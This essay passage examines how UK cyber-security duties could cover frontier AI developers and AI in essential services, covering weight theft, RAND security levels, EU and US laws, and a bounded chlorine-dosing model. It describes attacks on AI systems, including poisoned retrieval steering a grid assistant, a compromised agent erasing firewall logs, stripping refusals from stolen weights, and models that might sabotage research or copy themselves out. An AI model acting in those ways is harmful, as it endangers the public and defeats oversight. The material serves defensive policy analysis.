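Objective A, managing security risk, needs the fewest changes. A developer's board, like a water company's, fails if it works from out-of-date information. For the top grade on understanding threats (A2.b), the NCSC expects an organisation to know the steps a "capable and well-resourced" attacker would take to reach a target, and to justify its measures at each step. That requirement suits a developer well, as does the assurance rule (A2.c) that an organisation gets "not achieved" if it assumes it is secure because nothing has gone wrong so far.

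The difficulty is the phrase "essential function(s)", which appears throughout the indicators. To get the top grade on risk management (A2.a), an organisation must focus its approach on possible harm to its essential function. If that function is the API, a developer that focuses mainly on theft is, on a literal reading, focusing on the wrong risk. The asset inventory (A3.a) has the same problem. The weights behind the API would rank high because the service depends on them, but an unreleased model on a research cluster might not appear at all.

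The supply-chain rules also need some rewriting, because a developer's suppliers include everyone whose text it trains on. Thiergart and colleagues treat outside data much like outside hardware, as something that may already contain an attack when it arrives. They would hold the data in an isolated staging area until it passed automated checks and human review. They also concede that the best available screening is insufficient against sophisticated attackers, so an honest assessor couldn't give any developer the top grade for this outcome.

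Under Objective B, protection against attack, the access control principle carries over almost word for word. The NCSC already refers to users "or automated functions", which covers an AI agent with a login. The data security principle doesn't carry over, because it concerns access, modification or deletion that may have "an adverse impact on essential functions", as described in UK Government's *CAF objectives and components*, which covers an earlier version of the framework. A regulator could argue that model weights fall under another part of the principle, which covers information that would assist an attacker. Someone who holds the weights can search in private for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards, then use them on the live service. That argument is reasonable, but it covers the weights only as a tool for attacking the API.

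The size of the weights gives a developer a defence that the owner of a customer database lacks. If a model takes up *S* bytes and the connection out of the building carries *R* bits per second, copying it takes at least

$$t = \frac{8S}{R}$$

seconds. A one-terabyte model would leave over a 10-gigabit connection in about 13 minutes, but over a one-megabit connection it would take about 93 days. RAND's experts argued heatedly about limits of this kind. Some thought them incredibly useful and no great burden on legitimate users, while others thought them both ineffective and harmful. The arithmetic suggests how they could disagree. Imagine a service that sends customers a million tokens (fragments of words) a second, at four bytes each. That is 32 megabits per second, and a limit loose enough to allow it would also let the whole model out in under three days if the thief could disguise it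 as ordinary answers. A limit seems much more promising on a research cluster than on a busy API.

Detection (Objective C) matters more to a developer than to most operators. Staff notice when a pump stops, but they may not notice that a file has been copied, because the original is still there. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced, persistent groups last for years before anyone discovers them. The NCSC expects an organisation to know which of its systems normally communicate with each other. This is harder in a laboratory, where a researcher who moves a terabyte at two in the morning may be doing legitimate work. A developer also has to monitor its customers, because someone who collects enough of a model's answers can train an imitation on them.

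Objective D, minimising the impact of incidents, needs the most rewriting. The UK Government's *Independent Assurance Review Report* (2026), the specimen report on a fictional ministry, describes Objective D's two principles as fundamental to business continuity. For continuity, a developer would keep backups of the weights in several places and have a reliable way to recover lost encryption keys. To prevent theft, it would keep as few copies as possible, since RAND lists extra, less secure copies among the ways weights get stolen. RAND's highest security level even calls for keys that nobody can recover, so a developer that lost them would lose the model. The CAF doesn't specify which aim should take priority. A developer also needs a plan, which no water company has, for the weeks after someone steals a working copy of its product. It would have to decide, for instance, whom to warn and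 whether to help software makers find flaws before the thief does.

### The theft that interrupts nothing

In a hypothetical case, an engineer at the developer takes a bribe in March. She sends out a one-terabyte model at one megabit per second, hidden in routine traffic, and by mid-June a criminal group has all of it. The API works normally throughout. The group retrains the model to stop refusing harmful requests. In November it uses the model to find a flaw in the records software of several hospitals abroad, none of which has ever bought anything from the developer, and locks them out of their files.

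NIS incidents are usually measured by disruption to the service, and the theft causes none. The NIS Regulations do define the security of a system to include the confidentiality of its data, so regulation 10 covers the weights on the API's servers if the duty applies to those servers. But the regulator must then decide what level of security suits the risk, and under this regime it has learned to measure risk by harm to the service. If the engineer took the file from a research cluster that the API doesn't rely on, the duty wouldn't cover that cluster.

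A developer has reasons of its own to guard its weights, of course. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, argue that these aren't enough, and call for public investment in security that individual companies can't justify commercially. Let Δ*p* be the amount by which a security measure lowers the yearly chance of theft, *V* the developer's own loss from a theft and *H* everyone else's. On money alone, the developer buys the measure when its yearly cost *c* is below Δ*p* × *V*. Society would want it whenever

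$$c < \Delta p\,(V + H)$$

Suppose the measure costs £40 million a year and lowers the annual chance of theft from 3 per cent to 1 per cent, and a theft would cost the developer £1 billion and others £5 billion. The measure would save the developer an average of £20 million a year, less than its cost, so the developer would decline it. The combined saving for the developer and others would be £120 million a year. A security duty exists partly to close gaps like this, but a duty based only on disruption omits *H*, the harm to others, as the developer's own calculation does.

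Gekker and colleagues disclose that several of them work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and could profit if governments followed their advice. For that reason, RAND had independent reviewers check the recommendations. The size of *H* depends on who does the analysis, though the arithmetic does not.

### Rewriting the duty around harm to others

The wording would be easy to fix. Regulation 10 could require a developer to take appropriate and proportionate measures against harm to any person from the theft, alteration or unauthorised use of its models. That duty would cover the November attack on the hospitals, and the rest of the regulation could stay roughly as it is.

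A duty based on third-party harm would be much harder to apply to model theft. A regulator can count the homes that lost water, but to estimate the harm from a stolen model, it has to know what the model can do and what the thief could have done without it. RAND points out that once a developer has published a model, securing particular copies no longer has any value. By the same logic, the harm from a theft shrinks when somebody else publishes a model that is just as good. If that happened in October, the November attackers could have downloaded an equivalent model for free, and the bribe made little difference. The regulator therefore has to be able to judge models' capabilities and reassess them every few months.

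The harm also arrives late, possibly in another country, and the hospitals may never learn which model the attackers used. A regulator that waited for proof of harm would rarely act, so it would do better to judge the developer beforehand by the kind of attacker its defences could withstand. The CAF allows this, because regulators can already base a target profile on a category of attacker.

Proportionality then becomes the problem, because if the duty counts harm to anyone anywhere, almost any expense looks proportionate, including measures against the intelligence services of the largest states. RAND lists several US intelligence agencies among the organisations that invested heavily in security and still suffered severe breaches, so it would be odd to fine a company for a similar failure. Gekker and colleagues think no company can handle threats from such intelligence services alone, and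 want governments to share classified intelligence with developers and help to vet their staff.

So the redefinition works reasonably well against criminals and dishonest employees, provided that the law specifies the attacker and someone keeps track of what models can do. Against the most capable states, it requires a result that a developer probably can't achieve alone.

### RAND's five levels

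The terms for classes of attacker come from RAND's 2024 study, which drew on interviews with about 30 experts, including government security staff and people from frontier AI companies. RAND listed 38 ways to attack a developer, from guessing passwords to a military takeover of the building. Experts then helped score the feasibility of each, from 1 (low) to 5 (high), for five classes of attacker of increasing ability. RAND generally assigned a defensive measure to the level of the least able class for which the attack it stops scored above 1. For example, if a method of eavesdropping scored 1 for every class up to criminal syndicates and 3 for state-backed groups, the defence against it would belong at the fourth level.

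| Level | Attacker to withstand | Examples of what RAND adds at this level |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor authentication, access logs, basic staff training |
| SL2 | Professionals who make a moderate effort or pick targets opportunistically | Weights on servers only, guarded data centres, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Software that makes weights hard to copy, approval by several people for sensitive access, two independent layers of security |
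| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on output, encryption that protects weights while in use, vetting of investors, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone, eight independent layers |

Each level includes everything below it. Protection against the engineer who took the bribe starts at SL3, because SL2 does not cover insiders. The CAF's top grades describe attackers less precisely. "Capable and well-resourced" could mean a ransomware gang or a foreign intelligence service. If a developer scored "achieved" on all 41 outcomes, the result would not show whether it was nearer to SL3 or SL5.

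RAND has a good reason for this extra precision, which is that flexible frameworks let each organisation set its own security needs, and organisations can reach wildly different conclusions. That is less tolerable when an organisation's security matters to everybody else than when it bears most of the loss itself. But RAND describes the levels as neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime, and the scores roughly reflect the middle of expert opinion. The experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop anyone, while others believed nothing would seriously hinder the most capable states. Some also wanted to limit access to the weights to the low tens of people, which others thought unnecessary or unworkable.

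### Work on the highest level, and where developers are

RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet achieve SL5. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposed a US national effort to reach it. The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit project founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able, by 2028 or 2029, to move to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Its first draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, appeared in March 2026. Senior security staff from Anthropic and OpenAI contributed to the draft but do not necessarily endorse all of it.

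The draft assumes an attack comparable to 1,000 skilled people working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. It focuses on measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings and chips. The developer would do its training and internal work on a network with no outside connection. The weights would sit in "weight enclaves" inside that network, each in a single building, where only approved and digitally signed code can run. A physical limit on how much data each enclave can send out would make stealing the weights impractical even if every other defence failed. Engineers would have to carry larger amounts of data out on encrypted drives, and Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may rule out training one model across several sites.

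The draft also acknowledges that private vetting may not be enough without government help, and that it is unclear whether long-distance links between sites can withstand a determined state. It recognises that a model might itself sabotage research or copy itself out, and treats this as a kind of insider threat, but it contains no measures specific to it. That is a large gap, because the July attack on Hugging Face began with agents in a developer's own test.

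The isolation that RAND and the Task Force describe can't cover the network company's API. The Task Force's draft provides an isolated network for development, training and internal use, and RAND exempts weights in production from isolation. The copy of a model that an essential service depends on therefore can't have SL5 protection, at least with present technology. For a regulator, keeping a model always available to British operators conflicts with keeping it safe from foreign states. The regulator could achieve both aims only by applying them to different models, with the highest security level reserved for those the developer hasn't released.

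Developers are some way below that. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 commentary, puts frontier companies at roughly SL3. It also describes a reported breach in April 2026, in which an unauthorised group reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview model through access the company had given a contractor. Using a model without permission is very different from copying its weights, but the contractor's role matters because RAND calls for the whole supply chain to be secured at SL3. In *Security*, a May 2025 talk, a co-lead of the SL5 Task Force said that developers sometimes still kept weights on researchers' own machines and laptops, which falls short of SL2.

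The companies' own claims are harder to compare. Anthropic announced in May 2025 that it had applied its "ASL-3" security standard to Claude Opus 4. The standard is meant to stop roughly the attackers in RAND's third level, but not the most sophisticated state operations. OpenAI's 2025 framework had a "High" standard that listed sensible practices without naming the attackers they should stop. Either company may be more or less secure than its documents suggest, and outsiders have little other evidence except the occasional breach.

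### Laws written for developers

Several governments have written, or are writing, duties specifically for developers. The EU's are the broadest in force. Article 55 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55*, requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" to ensure "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection" for the model and its physical infrastructure. The Act presumes that a model carries systemic risk if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> floating-point operations (basic arithmetic steps). The experts who led the drafting of the accompanying code of practice assumed that these duties would apply to about 5 to 15 companies. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, they warn that hundreds of models may pass the threshold within a few years and ask the Commission to update it.

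This duty avoids several of the problems a British regulator would face. It applies whether the provider sells the model alone or inside another product, according to the European Commission's *Recital 114*, so a developer can't escape it by changing how it sells the model. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 115* extends the protection, where appropriate, to the model's whole lifecycle, so it also covers the research cluster. And because the duty concerns the model's risks to society, the Commission doesn't have to find an interrupted service first.

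The Act doesn't say what "adequate" means. The code of practice is more specific, and Future of Life Institute (2025) sets its wording beside the companies' own policies. A company that signs must keep the systemic risk from theft and unauthorised access "acceptable". It must set a goal stating which attackers it intends to keep out (Measure 6.1), then adopt measures that meet the goal (Measure 6.2). An example policy from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, shows how a company might do this, with RAND's SL3 as the minimum. The code is voluntary, and Future of Life Institute's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025) notes that a provider may show compliance in other ways. The Commission's enforcement powers date from 2 August 2026 and include fines of up to 3 per cent of a provider's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

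California took a different approach in SB 53, passed in 2025, which requires a large developer to write, publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The framework must cover how the developer secures unreleased weights, but the statute sets no level of security. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) reports that a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what would count as a violation.

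New York's RAISE Act, as amended, largely follows California's design. The text that legislators passed in 2025 included a vague outcome-based duty, which would have forbidden a developer to deploy a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended version dropped that duty.

Australia's plan is the newest and least settled. iTnews reports that ministers proposed it after an OpenAI agent accessed files linked to an old Medicare data portal in June. Companies would have to manage serious risks from their models and "maintain security controls across all stages of development and deployment". A new regulator would enforce these requirements.

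| Law | Who it covers | What the developer must do about security | How specific it is | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 55 | Providers of models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes above 10<sup>25</sup> operations | Protect the model and its infrastructure adequately | One general sentence; the code adds a named attacker and a list of measures | Up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
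| California SB 53 | Developers with models above 10<sup>26</sup> operations and annual revenue above $500 million | Publish a framework and follow it | Lists topics, sets no level | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers, on much the same test as California's | Publish a framework and follow it | Similar to California | Up to $1 million, then up to $3 million for later violations |
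| Australian AI standards (proposal) | All frontier AI companies that wish to operate in Australia | Maintain security controls throughout development and deployment | Awaits legislation | "Significant"; ministers have given no figure |

Only the EU's duty is clearly outcome-based. Even there, the company chooses which attackers to name, and the result depends on whether the Commission's AI Office is willing and able to call that choice inadequate. The code's lead drafters were worried about this and asked for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. California and New York require a company to publish a plan and keep to it. A law is usually outcome-based if it lets the authorities act against a developer that follows a weak plan to the letter. The same test applies to Illinois' SB 315, another state measure aimed at frontier developers. Australia's phrase "security controls" could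 mean any controls or only good ones, and the legislation will have to specify which.

There is a decent case for the Californian approach. Nobody has settled what adequate security for a frontier model is, and a legislature that guessed might lock in the wrong answer. Publication lets researchers, customers and rivals see what each company promises, and any company can copy the best ideas. Stelling and colleagues scored 12 companies' frameworks against 65 criteria taken largely from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The scores ranged from 8 to 34 per cent, with a median of 18. A company that adopted the best practice among its peers on each criterion would score 54 per cent, so much of the improvement could come from copying what other companies already do.

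But a law that punishes broken promises gives companies a reason to promise less. Stelling and colleagues found frameworks full of phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate", and commitments that had weakened between versions without clear justification. The companies wrote many of these frameworks before SB 53 took effect, so the law didn't cause the vagueness, but it does little to discourage it.

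These laws would treat the March theft differently. In the EU, the AI Office could immediately ask whether the developer's defences were adequate against a bribed employee, without the hospitals having to prove anything. In California, the outcome would depend on what the developer had written in its framework. If it had promised that two people would approve every copy of the weights, and the engineer had copied them alone, the state would have a clear violation and could seek a fine of up to $1 million. If the framework promised only "appropriate" access controls, the developer could argue that it had kept its word.

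## AI systems inside essential services

An operator that installs a model in its own service still has to show, under regulation 10, that its security measures suit the risk, whatever duties governments place on developers. The difficulty of showing this depends mostly on what the model can do without a person's approval.

### What operators install

Engineers often sort an industrial site's computers by the Purdue model, which runs from level 0 (sensors, pumps and valves) to levels 4 and 5 (the company's business networks). *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies, including the NCSC, uses these levels to show where AI is found. Predictive models trained on plant data are mostly at levels 0 to 3. Large language models, which read and produce text, are mostly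 at levels 4 and 5, where they sometimes work on data that staff have exported from the plant. A system's level is a poor guide to how much authority it has, since even a system on a business network can have a great deal.

Forecasts and advice carry the least risk. In CISA's worked example, an imaginary company wants 30 days' warning before a generator fails, and aims to cut downtime by 25 per cent and maintenance costs by 15 per cent. The example lists premature replacement of equipment as the risk, although a missed failure seems worse. The model only produces a recommendation, and an engineer decides what to do with it.

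An AI system that only gives advice can still have more authority in practice than it has formally. *SoK* (Thapa, Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues, 2026), a review of how advanced AI changes security risk in critical infrastructure, describes an assistant that helps an electricity grid's staff diagnose incidents but does not operate switches itself. An attacker corrupts one of the sources from which the assistant retrieves information, and the assistant recommends a switching action that is unsafe but plausible. The person on shift, who is short of time and has seen too many alerts, accepts the recommendation because it looks like normal procedure.

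Anomaly detectors don't move equipment either, but they influence what staff look at. CISA asks operators to compare a detector's false alarms with how often real faults occur, and simple arithmetic shows why. Suppose a detector checks 10,000 readings a day, wrongly flags one normal reading in a thousand and catches 99 per cent of real faults, which occur once every ten days. It produces about ten false alarms a day, so the chance that any given alarm is real is

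$$P(\text{fault} \mid \text{alarm}) \approx \frac{0.1 \times 0.99}{0.1 \times 0.99 + 10} \approx 1\%$$

Control room staff who have dismissed many false alarms will probably dismiss a real one too. A detector can therefore make them less attentive than they were before, even if its accuracy is high.

Some modern controllers already run small, pre-trained models that balance loads or help keep equipment in a known safe state. CISA advises operators to limit how much AI actively controls equipment without a person in the loop, partly because a problem can escalate before anyone notices it.

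AI agents can have the most authority because they choose their own sequence of actions and may hold logins to many systems. Six agencies from five countries, including the Australian cyber agency (ASD's ACSC) and again the NCSC, address them in *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026). In one of its scenarios, an agent approves purchases and writes to suppliers. To save trouble, the organisation gives it broad access to finance systems, email and contracts, and checks those permissions only once. An attacker who compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow inherits all of that access. The attacker then changes contracts and approves payments, and the logs look normal because a trusted agent took every action.

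### A dosing model with fixed limits

Suppose the water company from earlier, which supplies 600,000 people from four treatment works, installs a model at one of them to recommend the chlorine dose. Every ten minutes the model takes in the flow, temperature, cloudiness and recent chlorine readings, and outputs one number, the recommended dose in milligrams per litre (mg/L). The model has no connection to the pump. A conventional controller receives the number, applies rules an engineer wrote, and drives the pump.

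The controller has four rules:

- The dose stays between 0.8 and 1.8 mg/L.
- The dose changes by at most 0.1 mg/L every ten minutes.
- If no valid number arrives for 20 minutes, the controller goes back to the dosing rule that the works used before it had a model.
- If a separate chlorine analyser, which the model doesn't use, reads below 0.3 mg/L, the controller closes the outlet of the works and alerts an operator.

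The first two rules fit in one line. If the model asks for a dose *m* and the last dose was *u*<sub>t−1</sub>, the controller applies

$$u_t = \min\big(\max(m_t,\ \ell_t),\ h_t\big)$$

where the lower limit ℓ is whichever is higher, 0.8 or the last dose minus 0.1, and the upper limit *h* is whichever is lower, 1.8 or the last dose plus 0.1. If the dose is 1.0 and the model suddenly asks for 50, the dose creeps up for 80 minutes and stops at 1.8.

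These limits protect customers from too much chlorine better than from too little. Substances in the water react with some of the chlorine and use it up. Suppose they use up between 0.3 and 0.9 mg/L at the works. The highest permitted dose then leaves at most 1.5 mg/L in the water, which would bring complaints about the taste but is well below the World Health Organization's guideline value of 5 mg/L. The lowest permitted dose leaves nothing when the water uses up the most chlorine, so the water would go out without a disinfectant. The company could raise the lower limit to 1.2 mg/L, which would always leave at least 0.3 mg/L. But the works would then use more chlorine than it needs when the water uses up less, and the company presumably bought the model to avoid that waste.

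So the protection against under-dosing has to come from the separate analyser. After dosing, the water spends 30 minutes in a tank before it leaves the works. It reaches the analyser after ten minutes, and the analyser takes a reading every five minutes. In the worst case, under-dosed water arrives just after a reading, so the controller receives the low reading 15 minutes after the dose and has another 15 minutes to close the outlet. Thapa and colleagues propose the time from detection to containment as one of five criteria for judging AI in infrastructure, and here an engineer can calculate it from a drawing.

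Most of the safety case (a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe for a given use) now concerns the controller. Because the model sends a single number, engineers can test the controller by sending it −1, 0, 50, a line of text or nothing, without knowing why the model outputs one dose rather than another. Showing that the model's doses are usually good is a separate task with its own statistical limits, but the customers' safety doesn't depend on it.

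A model can perform poorly while staying within the limits. Its doses might be 0.2 mg/L too high all summer, which would waste chlorine and add to the by-products that chlorine forms with organic matter. No alarm would sound, so the company would need to find the problem by comparing laboratory samples and chemical bills with those of the other three works.

Thapa and colleagues call this kind of arrangement a bounded deployment, in which the operator deliberately limits the system's authority, its connections and how far the consequences of an error can spread. Here the controller limits the system's authority and the spread of consequences, and ordinary assurance covers most of the rest.

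### Assuring the dosing model

The CAF's outcome on assets (A3.a) calls for an inventory "at a suitable level of detail". For the controller, that means its make, location and software version. The dosing model's entry should also list the version of the weights, the training data, the sensors that feed it and the staff who can retrain it. CISA would add everything that relies on the model's output. Under an older NCSC indicator, a company gets "not achieved" if one or two key people hold the knowledge needed to run or recover a system and there is no succession plan. A company could easily be in that position if a single data scientist built the dosing model and then left.

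AI models built into other products are harder to list. Some industrial devices now include AI that may need an internet connection to work. CISA wants operators to use their contracts to find out what a device contains and where its model runs. It also recommends terms that let the operator switch AI features off. A water company can ask for all this, but whether the supplier agrees depends on how much it wants the company's business.

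Next the company has to define the boundary of the system it is assessing. CISA prefers designs that push data out of the plant to the AI system without giving that system a permanent connection back in. This suits the generator example, where the answer goes to an engineer's screen, but not dosing, where the model has to send a number back every ten minutes. If the supplier ran the dosing model in its own cloud, the company would have to keep a path open from the internet to its control network. The simplest solution is to run the model on a server inside the plant. CISA suggests asking suppliers whether their products can run this way.

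The CAF needs the least adapting on permissions. Under it, a company should identify each user and system individually and limit access to the minimum necessary. The dosing model's account can read the sensors and write one value. CISA adds that the logs should identify the AI system separately from ordinary machines and users. More important, neither the model nor anyone who can retrain it should be able to edit the controller's limits. An attacker who controlled the model could raise the dose to 1.8 mg/L, but one who could also change the limit to 18 mg/L could poison people. The file containing the limits should therefore have stronger protection than the model.

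The model sends 144 doses a day. A person who had to approve each one would soon do so without looking, and would provide less protection than the controller's four rules. It makes more sense to require approval only for rare decisions, such as changing the limits, and to let the operator on shift override the model at any time, using one switch to return to the old dosing rule without asking permission. CISA's recommendations allow this design. Where AI is updating control logic, CISA recommends using safety thresholds or alternative sensors to trigger human involvement.

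The override is useful only if the works can still run without the AI. CISA warns that staff who rely heavily on AI can lose the manual skills they need when it fails, and it tells operators to set thresholds at which a process reverts to non-AI control. The water company could run the works on the old rule for one day each month, and by hand once a year. Dated records of these exercises are good evidence. An assessor can also ask the night shift to demonstrate the switch, which may reveal that nobody on the shift has ever used it, a problem the documents would not show.

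People specified nearly everything an assessor has to judge about the dosing model, such as limits, logins and the timetable of exercises. The CAF was built to assess such things and handles them well.

An agent is much harder to limit because it can take many kinds of action, and some of them, such as sending an email, have no numeric minimum or maximum. In another scenario from ASD's ACSC, an organisation gives an agent broad write access so that it can install security patches. A malicious insider asks it to apply a patch everywhere and "clean up the firewall logs". The agent does both because its permissions allow both, whereas a conventional patching tool could only have installed the patch.

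The company could still limit an agent by narrowing its permissions. It could let the agent install only patches from an approved list, give it no write access to logs, stop it from changing its own privileges, and require a person's approval before it touches anything in a treatment works. ASD's ACSC recommends all these kinds of measures. The agent would be safer but noticeably less useful, and staff would probably object that it does little more than the old tool did.

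### Tools that nobody approved

All this assumes the company knows which AI it has. Often it doesn't, because staff also use AI tools without approval, which researchers call shadow AI. Between December 2025 and April 2026, Baruwal Chhetri, Tariq and colleagues at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, interviewed 32 senior people at 27 Australian operators: ten in water and sewerage, ten in energy and seven in communications. Their paper, *From Frontier to Shadow AI* (2026), describes the study as the first of its kind in critical infrastructure. Three of the researchers coded the first six interviews together to settle on categories, then coded the rest separately and compared their readings.

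Interviewees at 26 of the 27 organisations reported unapproved AI use. Some estimated it at "close to 80 or 90% of people", and one said that anyone who denied it was "probably dreaming". These accounts are impressions rather than measurements, but they are consistent across sectors and job levels. The remaining organisation had blocked unapproved tools early, which may have worked. Other interviewees doubted that blocks work at all, because staff can photograph a screen and use AI on their own phones, where their employer can't see it.

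Most of the use was for routine work, such as drafting reports and emails, looking up regulations, and getting help with code. Staff most often used ChatGPT, even where the employer had provided an approved tool, usually Microsoft Copilot. They started using public tools partly because utilities plan their spending in cycles of four or five years. An operator that hadn't budgeted for an approved tool could take years to buy one, while the public version cost little or nothing.

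Interviewees described several leaks, none of which they thought serious. Staff had uploaded engineering drawings, spreadsheets and draft regulatory submissions to public tools, and one organisation's monitoring had flagged more than 1,300 events in a month. Several interviewees were reassured that no customer data was involved, but that is a poor test of how serious a leak is for an operator of essential services. A drawing of a water company's control network could do more harm than a list of its customers, because it could help someone attack the network. The CAF's data security principle specifically covers such design details.

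No interviewee reported an unapproved agent, but this is only partly reassuring. The researchers interviewed senior people, who are often the last to hear about such things, and acknowledge that the study may under-represent what happens on the front line. Interviewees did mention administrators who installed tools without seeking approval, and staff who built their own systems for searching company documents, which managers discovered only when the builders wanted to share them. Agents have also become easier to set up since April.

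Shadow AI also comes from suppliers. Interviewees complained that suppliers switched on AI features in products the company had already approved, or changed the underlying model without notice. An inventory that lists every product correctly can therefore still miss some of the AI the company uses.

Few of the organisations banned the tools outright, although all blocked DeepSeek, a Chinese model, on government advice. Most preferred to monitor use, train staff and offer an approved substitute. One interviewee said that staff who are not given the tools will find a way to get them.

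The CAF doesn't apply to Australian operators, but if it did, shadow AI could earn them a "not achieved" on the outcome for writing policies (B1.a). One true statement from the "not achieved" column is normally enough for that grade, and this one describes shadow AI almost exactly: "People often or routinely circumvent policies, processes and procedures to achieve business objectives." An organisation could avoid the grade by permitting the tools, but it would then have to write rules for them and show that people followed those rules. A better option is to meet the top grade, which requires systems that stay secure even when staff don't follow the policy. In this case, that could mean keeping the drawings on machines that can't reach ChatGPT.

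Baruwal Chhetri and colleagues call the overall effect "assurance erosion". An operator may look compliant but be unable to prove it, because nobody logged which documents AI helped to write or what information staff gave the AI. This is a problem for outcome-based duties, which rely more heavily on evidence than prescriptive ones do. It seems easier to fix than most problems AI causes for regulators, because it mostly requires decent approved tools and ordinary monitoring.

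Two of the same researchers led the *SoK* review of how failures spread once AI is in place. The team started with five broad questions about new capabilities for attackers and defenders, entry points through data and suppliers, spread between connected systems, loss of effective control, and the capacity to respond. They split each into ten narrower questions and coded the existing literature against all fifty. Because the review relies on other people's work, it can't establish how often any of this happens. In the grid scenario, for instance, other tools reuse the assistant's wrong information, which delays the recovery, but the scenario is only illustrative.

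The review is more persuasive about the gap between research and practice. Researchers tend to test AI security measures offline, on models they can inspect. Operators use old equipment to run services that can't stop. They can't inspect their models and have few opportunities to test anything. Thapa and colleagues conclude that the most effective defences are rarely changes to the model alone. They favour measures that limit the consequences of an error, make the system's behaviour visible and keep people able to intervene. The dosing controller is a small example of this approach.

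### Guidance, standards and one law

Governments and standards bodies have been adapting their documents to cover AI in essential services, and these documents differ widely in legal force. For a British operator, the Cyber Assessment Framework (CAF) matters most. According to DataGuidance, the NCSC had acknowledged AI in an earlier version and promised to consider it in more detail later. NCC Group, a security consultancy, reports in *Introducing the Cyber Assessment Framework 4* that version 4.0 refers more explicitly to machine learning and automated decisions. Where these support an essential function, under the framework an operator should be able to see how they behave, how they make decisions and what could influence them. NCC Group adds that this doesn't make the CAF a compliance checklist for AI.

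The assessment depends largely on what the assessor accepts as visibility. The water company can show every input the dosing model received and every dose value it output, but not why a value was 1.3 mg/L rather than 1.2. A strict assessor could mark the company down for this. A more sensible one would accept the record of behaviour, because the controller makes the reason for each value less important. A company without a controller could not make this argument.

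CISA's guidance is more specific than the CAF. It says that language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial settings. It also says that existing AI standards mostly suit office computing, and that it is an open question whether current methods for explaining a model's decisions are adequate for industrial plant. It states that all actions under it are voluntary.

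The guidance on agents is stricter about where to use them. It tells organisations never to give an agent broad or unrestricted access, and to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks. Yet its first sentence says that agents increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and support mission-critical work. The six agencies evidently think some operators have already gone too far. Their guidance also recommends handling AI security within existing cybersecurity frameworks rather than as a separate discipline, which supports the view that a regime like the UK's can be extended to AI in operators' systems.

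Two further documents cover AI systems in general. EN 304 223, a standard from the European standards body ETSI, sets baseline security requirements for AI from design to disposal. It grew out of a UK code of practice, which the UK government's *Implementation Guide for the AI Cyber Security Code of Practice* describes as voluntary. In the United States, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) issued a preliminary draft of its Cyber AI Profile in December 2025. The draft applies NIST's widely used cybersecurity framework to securing AI systems, using AI for defence, and withstanding attacks that use AI. A company writing a contract can cite these documents instead of inventing its own requirements, but neither contains much about physical equipment such as pumps.

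| Document | What it adds for an operator | Binding? |
|---|---|---|
| CAF 4.0 | Visibility of how AI behaves and what could influence it | Indirectly, where a UK regulator uses the CAF |
| Guidance on AI in operational technology | Inventory of AI components; thresholds for reverting to conventional control | No |
| Guidance on agents | Low-risk tasks only; separate identities; approval points | No |
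| ETSI EN 304 223 | Baseline requirements from design to disposal | No, unless a contract or regulator requires it |
| NIST Cyber AI Profile (draft) | A way to fit AI into an existing security programme | No |
| EU AI Act, high-risk duties | Documentation, logging, human oversight, robustness | Yes, in the EU, from 2 December 2027 |

Voluntary guidance can still have some legal weight in Britain, because regulation 10 refers to the state of the art. If an agent with unrestricted access took down a water company's systems, the Drinking Water Inspectorate could point out that the NCSC had advised against giving agents such access. Although that advice was optional, the company would still need to explain why its own choice was appropriate.

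The EU AI Act is the only binding entry written for AI. Its high-risk category for infrastructure covers AI systems intended as safety components in supplying water, gas, heating or electricity, and in running road traffic or critical digital infrastructure. The company that provides such a system must manage its risks, document it, build in logging and human oversight, and make it suitably accurate, robust and secure. The operator must use it as instructed, assign competent people to oversee it and keep its logs. These duties were due to start in August 2026. An amending law that took effect in July postponed the Act's high-risk duties, as The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), and those for this category now start on 2 December 2027.

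If the works were in Belgium, for example, it would be hard to say whether the dosing model belonged in the high-risk category. The Act's definition of a safety component includes any component whose failure endangers people's health, which seems to cover a model used for chlorine dosing. However, the company could argue that the controller and the analyser, neither of which is AI, perform the safety function, and that no failure of the model alone can endanger anyone. If a regulator accepted this, good engineering would take the model out of the high-risk category. That would give companies a reasonable incentive to engineer their systems well, provided that somebody checks the engineering.

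The grid assistant might also fall outside, for a worse reason. The Act's test depends largely on a system's intended purpose, and the supplier could describe the assistant as a tool for diagnosis and planning with no safety function. Yet on a difficult night with one tired person in the control room, the assistant could have more influence over public safety than the dosing model will.

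## What testing can show about a learned component

The controller's four rules protect the water company's customers from most of the dosing model's possible mistakes. The company still has to show an assessor that the model's doses are usually good, because a run of low doses would make the controller close the outlet and interrupt the supply. Engineers have an established process for building such confidence in ordinary software, and testing is only the last part of it. But the dosing model is a neural network, made up of many simple units that each multiply their inputs by weights, add up the results and pass on the total. The earlier parts of the process work badly on a neural network, so testing has to supply much more of the evidence.

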